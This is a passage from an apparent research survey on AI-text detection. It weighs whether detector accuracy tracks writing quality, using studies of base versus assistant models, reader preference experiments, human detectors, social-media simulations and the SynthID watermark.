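| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order is the same in every domain, and it also holds for the share of words in matching runs of ten words or more. In short fiction that share is 68% for human text, 26% for base-model text and 12% for assistant-model text.

The human figures are probably too high for a fair comparison, because some of the human continuations are probably in the index word for word. The index includes essays from the site that supplied the college essays, a corpus of scientific papers, and years of posts from Reddit, where the stories came from. Opinion pieces, which the index covers less directly, show much smaller differences. The gap between base and assistant text does not have this problem, since both are new text written from the same openings. But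 long overlaps do not show that writing is good. A generator that copied stored human texts would score highest, and Anand and colleagues say that less overlap does not mean less natural prose.

### Evidence that people prefer the assistant

The best-known comparison is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, by Long Ouyang and colleagues. They trained GPT-3, a base model, further on demonstrations written by people and on people's rankings of its answers. Human labellers preferred the resulting models' answers to GPT-3's. Most preference tests since then have compared assistants with one another and left out base models.

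In a newer but small comparison, Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 50 sets of continuations from five of their model pairs, showing it each pair of texts in both orders. Counting a tie as half a win, the assistant's text won 94% of the comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the assistants scored 1.7 points higher for fluency and 2.8 points higher for relevance.

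The test favours the assistants because Claude, also an assistant model, may prefer prose like its own, and because relevance includes following explicit instructions, which the base models had not received. One of the researchers also rated 20 assistant–base pairs, a very small sample, without seeing which model had written which text. The assistants scored higher by 0.9 points for fluency and 1.0 for relevance, which is about half of Claude's gap for fluency and about a third for relevance.

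Commercial practice is consistent with these results. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) report in *DAMAGE*, a paper from the company that makes Pangram, that they leave base models out of their training data because these models write noticeably worse text and have far fewer users. But the better choice depends on the task, and a base model could be better for imitating ordinary people, for instance in simulated social media replies.

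For most tasks, then, people want the assistant model, whose text detectors catch more easily than the base model's. The excellent hotel descriptions discussed earlier are also easy to detect, because few hotels write that well. Post-training does not improve a model's writing in every way, since it also makes the writing more uniform.

### How post-training narrows style

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a curated set of good answers. A preference-based stage follows. In reinforcement learning, a program scores whole answers and the model learns to produce high-scoring ones. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers, one of which raters preferred. A base model's training rewards it for producing each kind of text as often as people do, but neither post-training stage does.

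*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the loss of variety to reinforcement learning's goal of maximizing the average score. Suppose people begin half of their replies to complaints with "Sorry about that" and half with "Thanks for telling us", and the scoring program gives the first opening 1.0 and the second 0.9. A model that uses the first opening in a share q of its replies has an average score of 0.9 + 0.1q. This is highest at q = 1, so the second opening disappears although it scored nearly as well. The total variation distance between the model's openings and people's is then 0.5, and a discriminator that sees only the opening can be right 75% of the time.

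Developers counter this narrowing by penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales. If the model starts at 50% for each opening and β is 0.05, the first opening ends up with 88% of the replies. The distance falls to 0.38 and the best possible detection accuracy to 69%. The penalty slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, and a full text contains many such choices.

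The change is visible in grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts ranged from academic articles and news to podcasts and film scripts. They then counted how often 66 grammatical and stylistic features appeared in the output. The table gives the feature rates for Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, as multiples of the human rate.

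| Feature | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, ...") | 1.02 | 2.61 |
| Nouns made from other words ("deforestation", "development") | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| Pairs joined by "and" ("nouns and verbs") | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| Adverbs | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Adjectives before a noun ("the big horse") | 0.83 | 1.04 |

The base model is usually nearer to the human rate, but not always, as the last row shows. Vocabulary also shifts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o using words such as "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as the human writers did. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models a dense, noun-heavy style and limits their ability to write in others.

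Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reached a similar result with 16 models and a broad sample of British English. They placed each text on six scales that linguists use to describe registers, such as narrative against non-narrative, and measured how far each model's continuations moved from the human ones. They compared these shifts with the natural difference between the first and second halves of the same human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. Most models moved towards a more informational and explicit style, although some assistants stayed close to the original.

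These results are average shifts, which give only partial evidence that a model's writing is close to human writing. A model could match the human average on every scale and still produce texts that are individually recognisable as machine-written, or that vary less than texts written by people.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* looks at diversity more directly by comparing news text from two generations of models with *New York Times* articles. Human news writing changed little between the two periods, but the newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of sentence structures, and especially of word types, than the older models, which had no such tuning. Because the models differ in age as well as in training, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

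*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares published checkpoints from each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open model family, so the age of the model is not a factor. It tests whether diversity is lost because assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, or because post-training changes the model itself. It attributes the loss to the model's weights rather than the reasoning format, so changing only the format of the answer is unlikely to restore diversity.

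### What detectors have learned to recognise

Detectors may flag so few base-model texts because those texts are close to human writing, as the grammatical evidence suggests, or because the detectors never learned what base-model text looks like. A low flag rate alone does not favor either explanation.

Masrour and colleagues report that the machine text in Pangram's main training data came entirely from assistant models, namely versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemini. In a final round they added a small amount of data from RAID, a public benchmark that also covers some models without instruction tuning. Their account dates from January 2025, and the version that Anand and colleagues used may have been trained differently. But if its training data still contained little base-model text, the 9.2% flag rate largely reflects that gap. Pangram left base-model text out partly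 because its quality was low, so the detector would be least accurate on the text that the company considered worst.

In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) train a detector on human text and on machine text that came only from assistants. The detector uses a fixed language model and two learned prompts, one fitted to each kind of text, and labels a new text according to which prompt makes it more probable. Its average AUROC was 0.944 on text from assistants and 0.776 on text from base models.

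A detector trained on assistant text could do worse on base-model text because that text is unfamiliar or because it is harder to tell from human writing. The drop in accuracy does not show which explanation is right. Finding out requires training a discriminator on base-model text.

### Discriminators trained on base-model text

When GPT-2, a base model, was current, researchers ordinarily trained detectors on base-model text. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes RoBERTa classifiers that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output and that detected it with 95% accuracy. Ippolito and colleagues also trained their discriminators on GPT-2 output. These results show that base-model text can be detectable, but GPT-2 produced much weaker text than the base models of 2024.

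Reinhart and colleagues did the experiment with Llama 3. They trained a classifier for each model, including the two base versions, to distinguish its continuations from the human ones. Each classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and used only the 66 features. Accuracy was typically between 93% and 98%. An accuracy of 93% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.86, so on this evidence base text is clearly distinguishable from human writing. Pangram's 9.2% flag rate, taken alone, would establish a lower bound of no more than about 0.09.

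A simpler linear model given the same features was less accurate than the random forest on base text, classifying only about 75% of it correctly. The random forest can use combinations of features, so base text seems to differ from human text more in how constructions occur together than in how often each one occurs.

Reinhart and colleagues took the classifiers trained on base text and tested them on scientific abstracts, half of them real and half written by GPT-3.5, an assistant model. The classifiers scored 50%, no better than guessing. The abstracts were also a new genre and a new task for them, so the type of model may not be the only cause. Still, Pangram had the opposite weakness, since it did poorly on base text.

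These experiments support a modest version of the claim that base models write more like people. Reinhart and colleagues found that base text is closer to human text than assistant text is, as did Milička and colleagues. But much of the difference between a 9.2% and a 98.5% flag rate may come from the detectors' training data. Even with a discriminator that detects both versions well, the base model would probably still be harder to detect, although people like it less.

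It is still uncertain how much harder base-model text is to detect than assistant text, because the two studies treated base text differently. Reinhart and colleagues removed non-responses, nonsense such as strings of punctuation, and anything under 100 words, but they did not screen for repetition or drift as Anand and colleagues did. Their classifier may therefore have succeeded partly by detecting broken passages. They also did not match the length of each continuation to that of the human one, and one of their features, the variety of words in a text, depends on length.

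None of these studies trained a discriminator on base text that had been filtered and matched for length as Anand and colleagues did. That would need a few thousand more continuations and a classifier such as RoBERTa, trained once to tell base text from human writing and once to tell assistant text from the same human writing. An accuracy near 90% on the base text would mean that the low flag rates came mainly from a gap in the detectors' training. If several strong discriminators stayed near 50%, the filtered base text would be close to human writing, and the generator that people reject would score best on detection accuracy.

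## Reader preference compared with detector scores

Detector scores and readers' opinions are easiest to compare when both cover the same texts and the readers do not know who wrote them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected data of this kind on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They mainly addressed the legal question of whether AI text can compete with the books it was trained on, but their data also show when detector scores match readers' preferences and when they do not.

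### Fifty authors, two kinds of generator

Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Together they produced three passages for each of 50 authors. Three assistant models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers, which consisted of 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline based on a real passage. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with one from a model.

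For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the excerpt. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one passage, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs.

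Two groups judged the pairs without knowing the source. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States, recruited online. Readers chose either the better-written passage or the one closer in style to the author's original, which they were shown. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The results are odds ratios, here the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that a reader picks the human one, so a value above 1 favours the AI. In a choice between two texts, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and makes the preference look larger than it is. An odds ratio of 5.42 means readers chose the AI passage 2.3 times as often as the human one, or 70% of the time.

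| Question | Readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of choices | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Better written | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closer in style | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Closer in style | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

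### Experts and general readers

Experts rejected the prompted AI passages nearly three times in four. General readers thought the same passages slightly better written than the human ones and equally close in style. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to the human ones, general readers by the wider margin.

The groups also differed in how much their members agreed. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted pairs it was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers, so the general readers' 57% is a slight average preference among people who often disagreed. For the fine-tuned pairs the experts' kappa rose to 0.67, which implies that all three experts gave the same verdict on about three quarters of the pairs. Their 58% therefore reflects a mix of clear wins and clear losses for the AI, not a judgment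 that the passages were equally good.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that the experts and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of the characters, imagery and sentence structure. For example, all three experts preferred a human imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte to GPT-4o's prompted one, and two of them objected to the same simile about overcooked spaghetti in GPT-4o's version. All three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage, two of them for its narrative voice. The expert majorities that Chakrabarty and Dhillon report, 82.7% for the human text before fine-tuning and 62% for the AI text afterwards, are larger than those in the table, probably because they count the majority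 verdict on each pair.

The human passages were short exercises in imitation by early-career writers, so these results do not show how AI compares with the authors themselves. The fine-tuned models also learned from an author's complete works, while the writers received 20 passages. The published confidence intervals account for each reader judging many pairs, but not for there being only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author. Still, with both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned passage won most of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors.

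### What the detector scores predicted

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. Neither flagged any human passages. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged 3% of the AI passages and GPTZero flagged none. Fine-tuning made the text much harder to detect, and both groups of readers judged it better, as one would expect if low detectability meant high quality.

Among the prompted passages, experts tended to prefer those with lower detector scores, but general readers did not. In the researchers' statistical model, an expert had a 69% chance of judging a passage better written if its Pangram score was 0.1, and a 31% chance if its score was 0.9. For general readers, the chance rose slightly with the score, from 44% to 56%, and the chance of preferring a passage's style stayed at 50%.

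Even the experts' result does not show that they preferred the less detectable AI passages. The statistical model includes both passages in every pair, and nearly all the human passages had Pangram scores close to 0 while nearly all the prompted ones scored close to 1, so the score almost amounted to a record of who wrote the passage. Its odds ratio for the experts' quality judgements is 0.13, the same as the odds ratio for AI against human authorship. The analysis does show that Pangram recognises AI text and that the experts disliked that text.

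Detectability does not seem to explain why experts preferred one of the three prompted models to the other two. They chose Claude's passage as better written 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Yet the three models were about equally detectable. Pangram missed only four or five of the 150 prompted passages, so it must have flagged at least 90% of Claude's.

After fine-tuning, the link between detector score and reader preference weakened sharply, mainly because almost no fine-tuned passage had a high score. Human and AI passages both scored near 0, so the score could no longer predict which one an expert would pick. The estimated slope for experts turned positive, but it was so uncertain that a passage scoring 0.9 could have had anywhere from a 37% to an 89% chance of being chosen.

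Chakrabarty and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the statistical link between two variables is accounted for by a third, to examine why the experts disliked detectable text. Their main candidate explanation was cliché density, the share of a passage's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers kept only those they both accepted. Cliché density correlated at 0.60 with the Pangram score.

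For the prompted passages, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector score and expert preference, and all three stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The paper's abstract attributes the reversal in preference to fine-tuning removing quirks such as clichés. The figures support a weaker claim, that clichés explain about a sixth of the experts' aversion and three quarters of it has some other cause. The analysis is also correlational, since nobody edited the clichés out of a passage to see whether experts would change their minds. The drop to 1.3% adds little, because hardly any link remained to explain after fine-tuning.

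### One flagged passage in thirty

The 3% flag rate for fine-tuned text is one passage out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as 17%. The choice of classifier matters more than the small sample, because Pangram's makers trained it mainly on assistant text, and fine-tuning on novels removes much of the assistant style. One would therefore expect a low flag rate even if the fine-tuned models had recognisable habits of their own.

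To find out, someone would have to train a discriminator on the fine-tuned models' output, which the researchers did not do. That would take thousands of passages instead of 30, but the researchers put the cost of generating 100,000 words at $3, so 3,000 passages of 400 words would cost under $40 once the models have been fine-tuned.

The readers' votes suggest that such a discriminator would succeed. General readers thought the fine-tuned passage better written 70% of the time, so a rule that labels the passage the reader prefers as "machine" is right 70% of the time. If all the votes on each author's pairs are pooled, the rule identifies the machine for 28 of the 30 authors, and for 29 if it uses the style question. The rule requires knowing beforehand that readers favour the AI, but a discriminator learns this kind of fact from labelled examples.

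The bound that Sadasivan and colleagues used gives a rough estimate of the difference Pangram missed. Being right in 70% of pairs requires a total variation distance of at least 0.22 between the fine-tuned passages and the human ones. Pangram's result alone would establish a distance of only about 0.03.

If no classifier of any kind could separate two sources, readers in a blind comparison would choose each about half the time. A strong preference for AI text over human text is therefore evidence that the AI text is detectable. Detection accuracy measures how well the sources can be told apart, not which one is better.

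This difference is between the fine-tuned models and the writers who imitated the same authors. It doesn't measure how far the models' output is from the authors' own prose, and a discriminator trained on the books might give a different result.

### People as detectors

Chakrabarty and colleagues never asked their readers who had written a passage, so their study cannot show whether readers could tell. Most researchers who study people as detectors ask them who wrote a text but not whether it is good.

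In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 workers on Mechanical Turk each judged five texts of a little over 100 words. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, half written by people and half by either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. The workers were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 test and 49.9% of the time in the GPT-3 test, which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident in both tests.

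The reasons workers gave for their judgments help explain the failure. In a sample of 150 explanations, nearly half of the points concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and only a quarter concerned content. GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form. Workers also disagreed about what mistakes indicated, as some took spelling errors as a sign of a human writer while others thought machines had poor grammar.

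Clark and colleagues then tried three brief kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, all judging GPT-3 text. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after practice on matched pairs of human and machine text, and 55% after three practice rounds with the answers explained. Only the last gain was significant, and it was not significant within any one type of text. More capable raters can do better, as the students in Ippolito and colleagues' sampling experiment did with GPT-2.

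Experience seems to help far more than brief training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Each human article had a machine-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The first batch contained 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four annotators who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five annotators who often used such models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

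The frequent users received no feedback on whether their answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles across five batches, two of which contained text altered to avoid detection. Of the five automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram did about as well.

Infrequent users treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Infrequent users also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but frequent users knew that machines made fewer grammatical errors. Frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and they also mentioned dull ideas and quotations that all sounded alike.

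The frequent users' skill, like a trained classifier's, did not always carry over to a new generator. One of them, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, caught 97% of the GPT-4o articles without a false alarm, but in the Claude batch caught only 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. Another had caught at least 87% in each earlier batch but caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, because that model used contractions and slang, which the annotator took as signs of a human writer. These failures did not show in the majority vote because the five annotators relied on different clues. The sample was also small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. The result therefore shows what some people can do, but not how common the skill is.

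Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI text, images and voices, and found that they generally cannot do so reliably. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one, Hungarian readers of stories were right 66% of the time. In the other, people who had been warned that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned. This suggests that people may miss AI text partly because they are not looking for it.

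The count of two understates how well people did in the studies. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size for each estimate, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. In one study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, even that result does not count as clearly better than chance. The review also searched only Scopus, which may miss computer science papers, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. For application statements and academic writing, average accuracy was 58%, which is low but better than chance.

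In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news fragments, many of them written by six language models, on separate scales for human or machine and for real or fake. They found no significant difference between the source ratings of human and machine text. This is weaker evidence than the study's size suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, leaving very few human ones for comparison. The totals are also hard to reconcile, because 1,054 people rating at least five fragments each would have produced more than 5,000 judgements, and the paper reports 2,318. The separate scales are still useful, because who wrote a story does not determine whether it is true.

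### Guessing, classifying and liking

A classifier can detect machine text that people miss. In Russell and colleagues' first batch, the infrequent users did little better than chance, while Pangram classified all 60 articles correctly. People can also detect text that a classifier misses. On the unaltered o1-Pro articles, the frequent users' majority vote caught 97%, while Binoculars, set to make very few false alarms, caught 10%. A classifier's accuracy depends on its training data, while a person's depends on how much machine text they have read and on their beliefs about how machines write, which may be wrong.

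People do not necessarily prefer text that they cannot identify as machine-written. The workers in Clark and colleagues' study could not tell GPT-3's text from human text, but labellers in OpenAI's InstructGPT study preferred answers from models trained further from the GPT-3 base model. In other cases, readers both fail to identify machine text and prefer it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a poetry study in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems above the human ones for rhythm and beauty. This may be because they assumed that people had written the poems they liked. Ramos likewise found that evaluators often judged AI-written application statements and manuscripts to be better than human ones.

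Texts can be distinguishable even when readers' preferences are evenly split. General readers chose the prompted passages as closer in style 51% of the time, yet the detector Pangram flagged 97% of those passages. The readers either did not notice the features the detector used or did not mind them.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affect how they judge it. Dibia cites an experiment in which readers rated news articles more favourably when told that a person had written them, although the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility in a blind test. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured preferences between unlabelled texts, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether readers would still choose the AI passages if they knew that AI had written them.

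Dibia also examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected that an AI had written the book in 4.4% of these reviews, and in 35% of the reviews of books about generative AI. Those who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than the other reviewers did. Some cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing. Dibia did not establish who had written the books, so the reviews are better evidence of what readers disliked than of whether they could detect AI writing.

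## Changing detectability on purpose

If detectability measured quality, lowering it on purpose should make text better and raising it should make text worse. Most of the studies so far compared unmodified generators. Other researchers have deliberately changed detectability through prompts, selection, training or a hidden mark in the text, and some also measured how else the text changed.

### Simulated replies on three social networks

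Some social scientists now use language models to simulate social media users, for example to test a new way of ranking posts. These simulations are useful only if the models write roughly as users do. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine publicly downloadable models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum, with each reply imitating a particular user. Eight of the models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, has 70 billion.

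The team trained a BERT discriminator on each model's replies and averaged its accuracy over three runs. They also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the real user's reply, using the cosine similarity of the two replies' embeddings. This is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

The standard prompt includes a persona, a short description of the user's interests and style that GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies. With these prompts, detection accuracy never fell below 85% for any model on any platform, so the total variation distance from human messages was at least about 0.7. Replies on X were the hardest to detect. Base models were less detectable than assistant models, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. Llama 3.1 70B was about as detectable as base models a ninth of its size, or more so. Zellers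 and colleagues had found that larger versions of Grover were harder to detect, but Pagan and colleagues tested only one large model, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The team then added examples of the user's own replies and related earlier posts to the prompts, and also fine-tuned the models. The best combination for each model lowered detection accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, and by 15 to 20 in the most favourable cases. Accuracy for most base models ended up between 75% and 85%. The examples and earlier posts helped nearly every model, while the persona description alone made almost no difference. Fine-tuning helped assistant models but made several base models easier to detect.

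Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found a clearer benefit from fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples of users' replies on X, once in English and once in German. The fine-tuned replies were the hardest for classifiers to detect, and replies from the same model without fine-tuning were the easiest. The fine-tuned replies were also closer to human ones in all eight comparisons of average style and content. Qwen3 8B is an assistant model, so this fits the split that Pagan and colleagues found.

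Lower detectability did not bring the replies closer to what the real users had said. With the best prompts, median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

### Choosing one reply out of twenty

In their most direct test, Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies to every post, using its best prompts, and then chose one of the 20 in two ways. One method used a second classifier to pick the reply most likely to pass as human, and the other picked the reply most similar to the real user's. The table gives the median similarity to the real reply.

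| Platform | Persona prompts | Best prompts, no selection | Least detectable of 20 | Most similar of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The second column comes from a separate analysis in the paper, so its persona medians, quoted above, differ slightly from those in the first column. The paper also reports the Bluesky figure of 0.28 as 0.26 in one place.

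Picking the least detectable reply lowered the BERT discriminator's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points for most models, though never to 50%. It also lowered the replies' median similarity to the real ones, compared with persona prompts, from 0.36 to 0.32 on Bluesky, from 0.19 to 0.17 on X and from 0.25 to 0.19 on Reddit. Picking the most similar reply raised the median to 0.51 on Bluesky, 0.32 on X and 0.36 on Reddit, but did not reliably reduce detectability. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what people actually say are competing goals.

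Their figures support a weaker claim. Similarity to the real replies fell with the richer prompts, before any selection for low detectability. On Bluesky, the least detectable replies were closer to the real ones than unselected replies from the same prompts were, and on X and Reddit the difference was only 0.01.

The two selection methods also chose the same reply 5% to 10% of the time. With 20 candidates, two unrelated criteria would agree 5% of the time. The overlap would be below 5% if the most human-sounding replies tended to stray furthest from the real reply. So among replies to the same post, detectability and similarity look nearly unrelated, which is enough to rule out using one to measure the other.

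The rise to 0.51 was partly inevitable because the researchers compared all 20 candidates with the real reply and kept the closest, which had to score above a typical candidate. The result shows that the models can produce closer replies, but selecting them this way requires the real reply, so it would not work for simulating a reply that nobody has written yet.

### Classifiers as stricter judges than people

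Pagan and colleagues argue that classifiers are a stricter test than human judges, and that earlier simulations seemed realistic partly because people miss subtle differences. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which Pagan also worked on, provides some support. When 203 people saw pairs of Reddit conversations on the same post, one real and one written by a model, they picked the real one 61% of the time. Their accuracy was 66% when the model was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama 3 70B. Comparing two texts is usually easier than judging one, so the advantage of a classifier that reaches 85% on single replies may be larger than it looks. But the two studies used different models, and one tested whole conversations while the other tested single sentences.

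A stricter judge notices more differences from human text, whether or not they matter to a reader. One of the strongest clues in Pagan and colleagues' data was toxicity, because language models, and assistants especially, are less abusive than real users. A simulation of political arguments needs to include that abuse, but for most other purposes, learning to insult people would make a generator worse even though it would be harder to detect.

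The experiment is also a limited test of quality. A one-sentence reply is rarely long enough to contain an incoherent argument or a story that contradicts itself. The discriminator seems to have read each reply without the post it answered, so an irrelevant reply could pass. Li and colleagues had the same problem with dialogue models, whose haphazard replies scored well.

Nobody rated the replies for quality either, but the correlation of 0.097 between machine probability and human ratings in *The Truncation Blind Spot* allows a rough estimate. If two properties follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the candidate that ranks highest of 20 on the first property is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on that property and 1.87r standard deviations above the mean on the second. If the same correlation held among the 20 replies to a post, the least machine-like reply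 would be rated about 0.18 standard deviations below the mean on average. The correlation was not statistically significant, so choosing that reply might not change quality or might improve it slightly, but there is no sign of a large gain.

Similarity to one real reply, like word overlap, is a weak substitute for such ratings because two good replies to the same message may have little in common. Pagan and colleagues do not report how similar two people's replies to the same post are, which would be a helpful comparison. Without it, a median similarity of 0.19 on X could mean that the models' replies miss the point or that people's replies vary just as much.

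*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) analyses a related problem in simulations that predict a user's reaction. Suppose half of users would praise a post, 30% would criticise it and 20% would joke about it. One model has learned exactly these probabilities, and another wrongly gives a joke the highest probability. If the one recorded reply is a joke, the second model's best guess is right and the first model's is wrong, so the worse model scores higher. Such accidents tend to average out over many posts. But a model that always predicts praise would still tie with the perfect one, because both have praise as their best guess, even though its distance from the real distribution of reactions is 0.5.

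### Making text easier to detect

A developer can also make text more detectable by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that a program can find. The best-tested example is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and reports a test of whether users noticed it.

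SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only how the program draws each word. Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" a model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 50% each. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It combines the last four tokens with a secret key and uses the result to assign each word a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It draws two candidates from the model's probabilities.
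3. If the candidates differ, it keeps the one with the higher score, and it breaks ties at random.

When "tea" has a score of 1 and "coffee" a score of 0, the program writes "tea" unless both draws are "coffee", so "tea" appears 75% of the time. But "coffee" has the higher score just as often in other contexts or under other keys, so "tea" keeps its probability of exactly 50% when averaged over all keys. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. In practice the program runs a knockout tournament with many rounds (30 in most of their experiments), each with new scores.

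To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. In the tea-and-coffee case, one round raises the expected average to 0.625. If a text contained 200 such choices, about 125 would score 1, compared with 100 by chance, a gap of 3.5 standard deviations. Real text contains many words that the model is nearly certain of, and these carry almost no evidence because the model has little to choose between. Extra rounds make up for some of this lost evidence.

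Google tested the non-distortionary version on about 20 million Gemini responses. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both rates are shares of the feedback received, so the sample size is the number of clicks, which is presumably far smaller than 20 million. In a separate test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

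So the watermark made the text much easier to identify for anyone with the key, and readers liked it equally well. This bears more on attribution, meaning whether a particular company's model wrote a text, than on the accuracy of a trained discriminator. The watermark favours certain words in certain contexts, but a discriminator learns from examples without the key, so that pattern should be very hard for it to find. This is a practical case of the computational limits on discriminators that Sadasivan and colleagues discussed. Google's experiment therefore doesn't show how readers would react to text that is easier for an ordinary discriminator to detect.

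SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates in each match. This setting strengthens the watermark but lowers quality somewhat, which Dathathri and colleagues measured by how improbable the text becomes. Here the more detectable text is worse, as we would expect if detection accuracy measured quality, but only because the developer gave up some quality for a stronger watermark.

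Post-training tends to make a model's word choices more predictable, which leaves less room for a watermark. But it also makes the text much easier for ordinary detectors to recognise, as the comparison of base and assistant models showed.

### When detectability becomes the target

Some studies use a classifier's accuracy to judge how realistic a simulation is. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which compares ways of simulating social networks with language models, uses a BERT classifier as its only measure of realism and treats harder-to-detect threads as more realistic. Researchers who choose their models and settings by this score are in effect optimising it.

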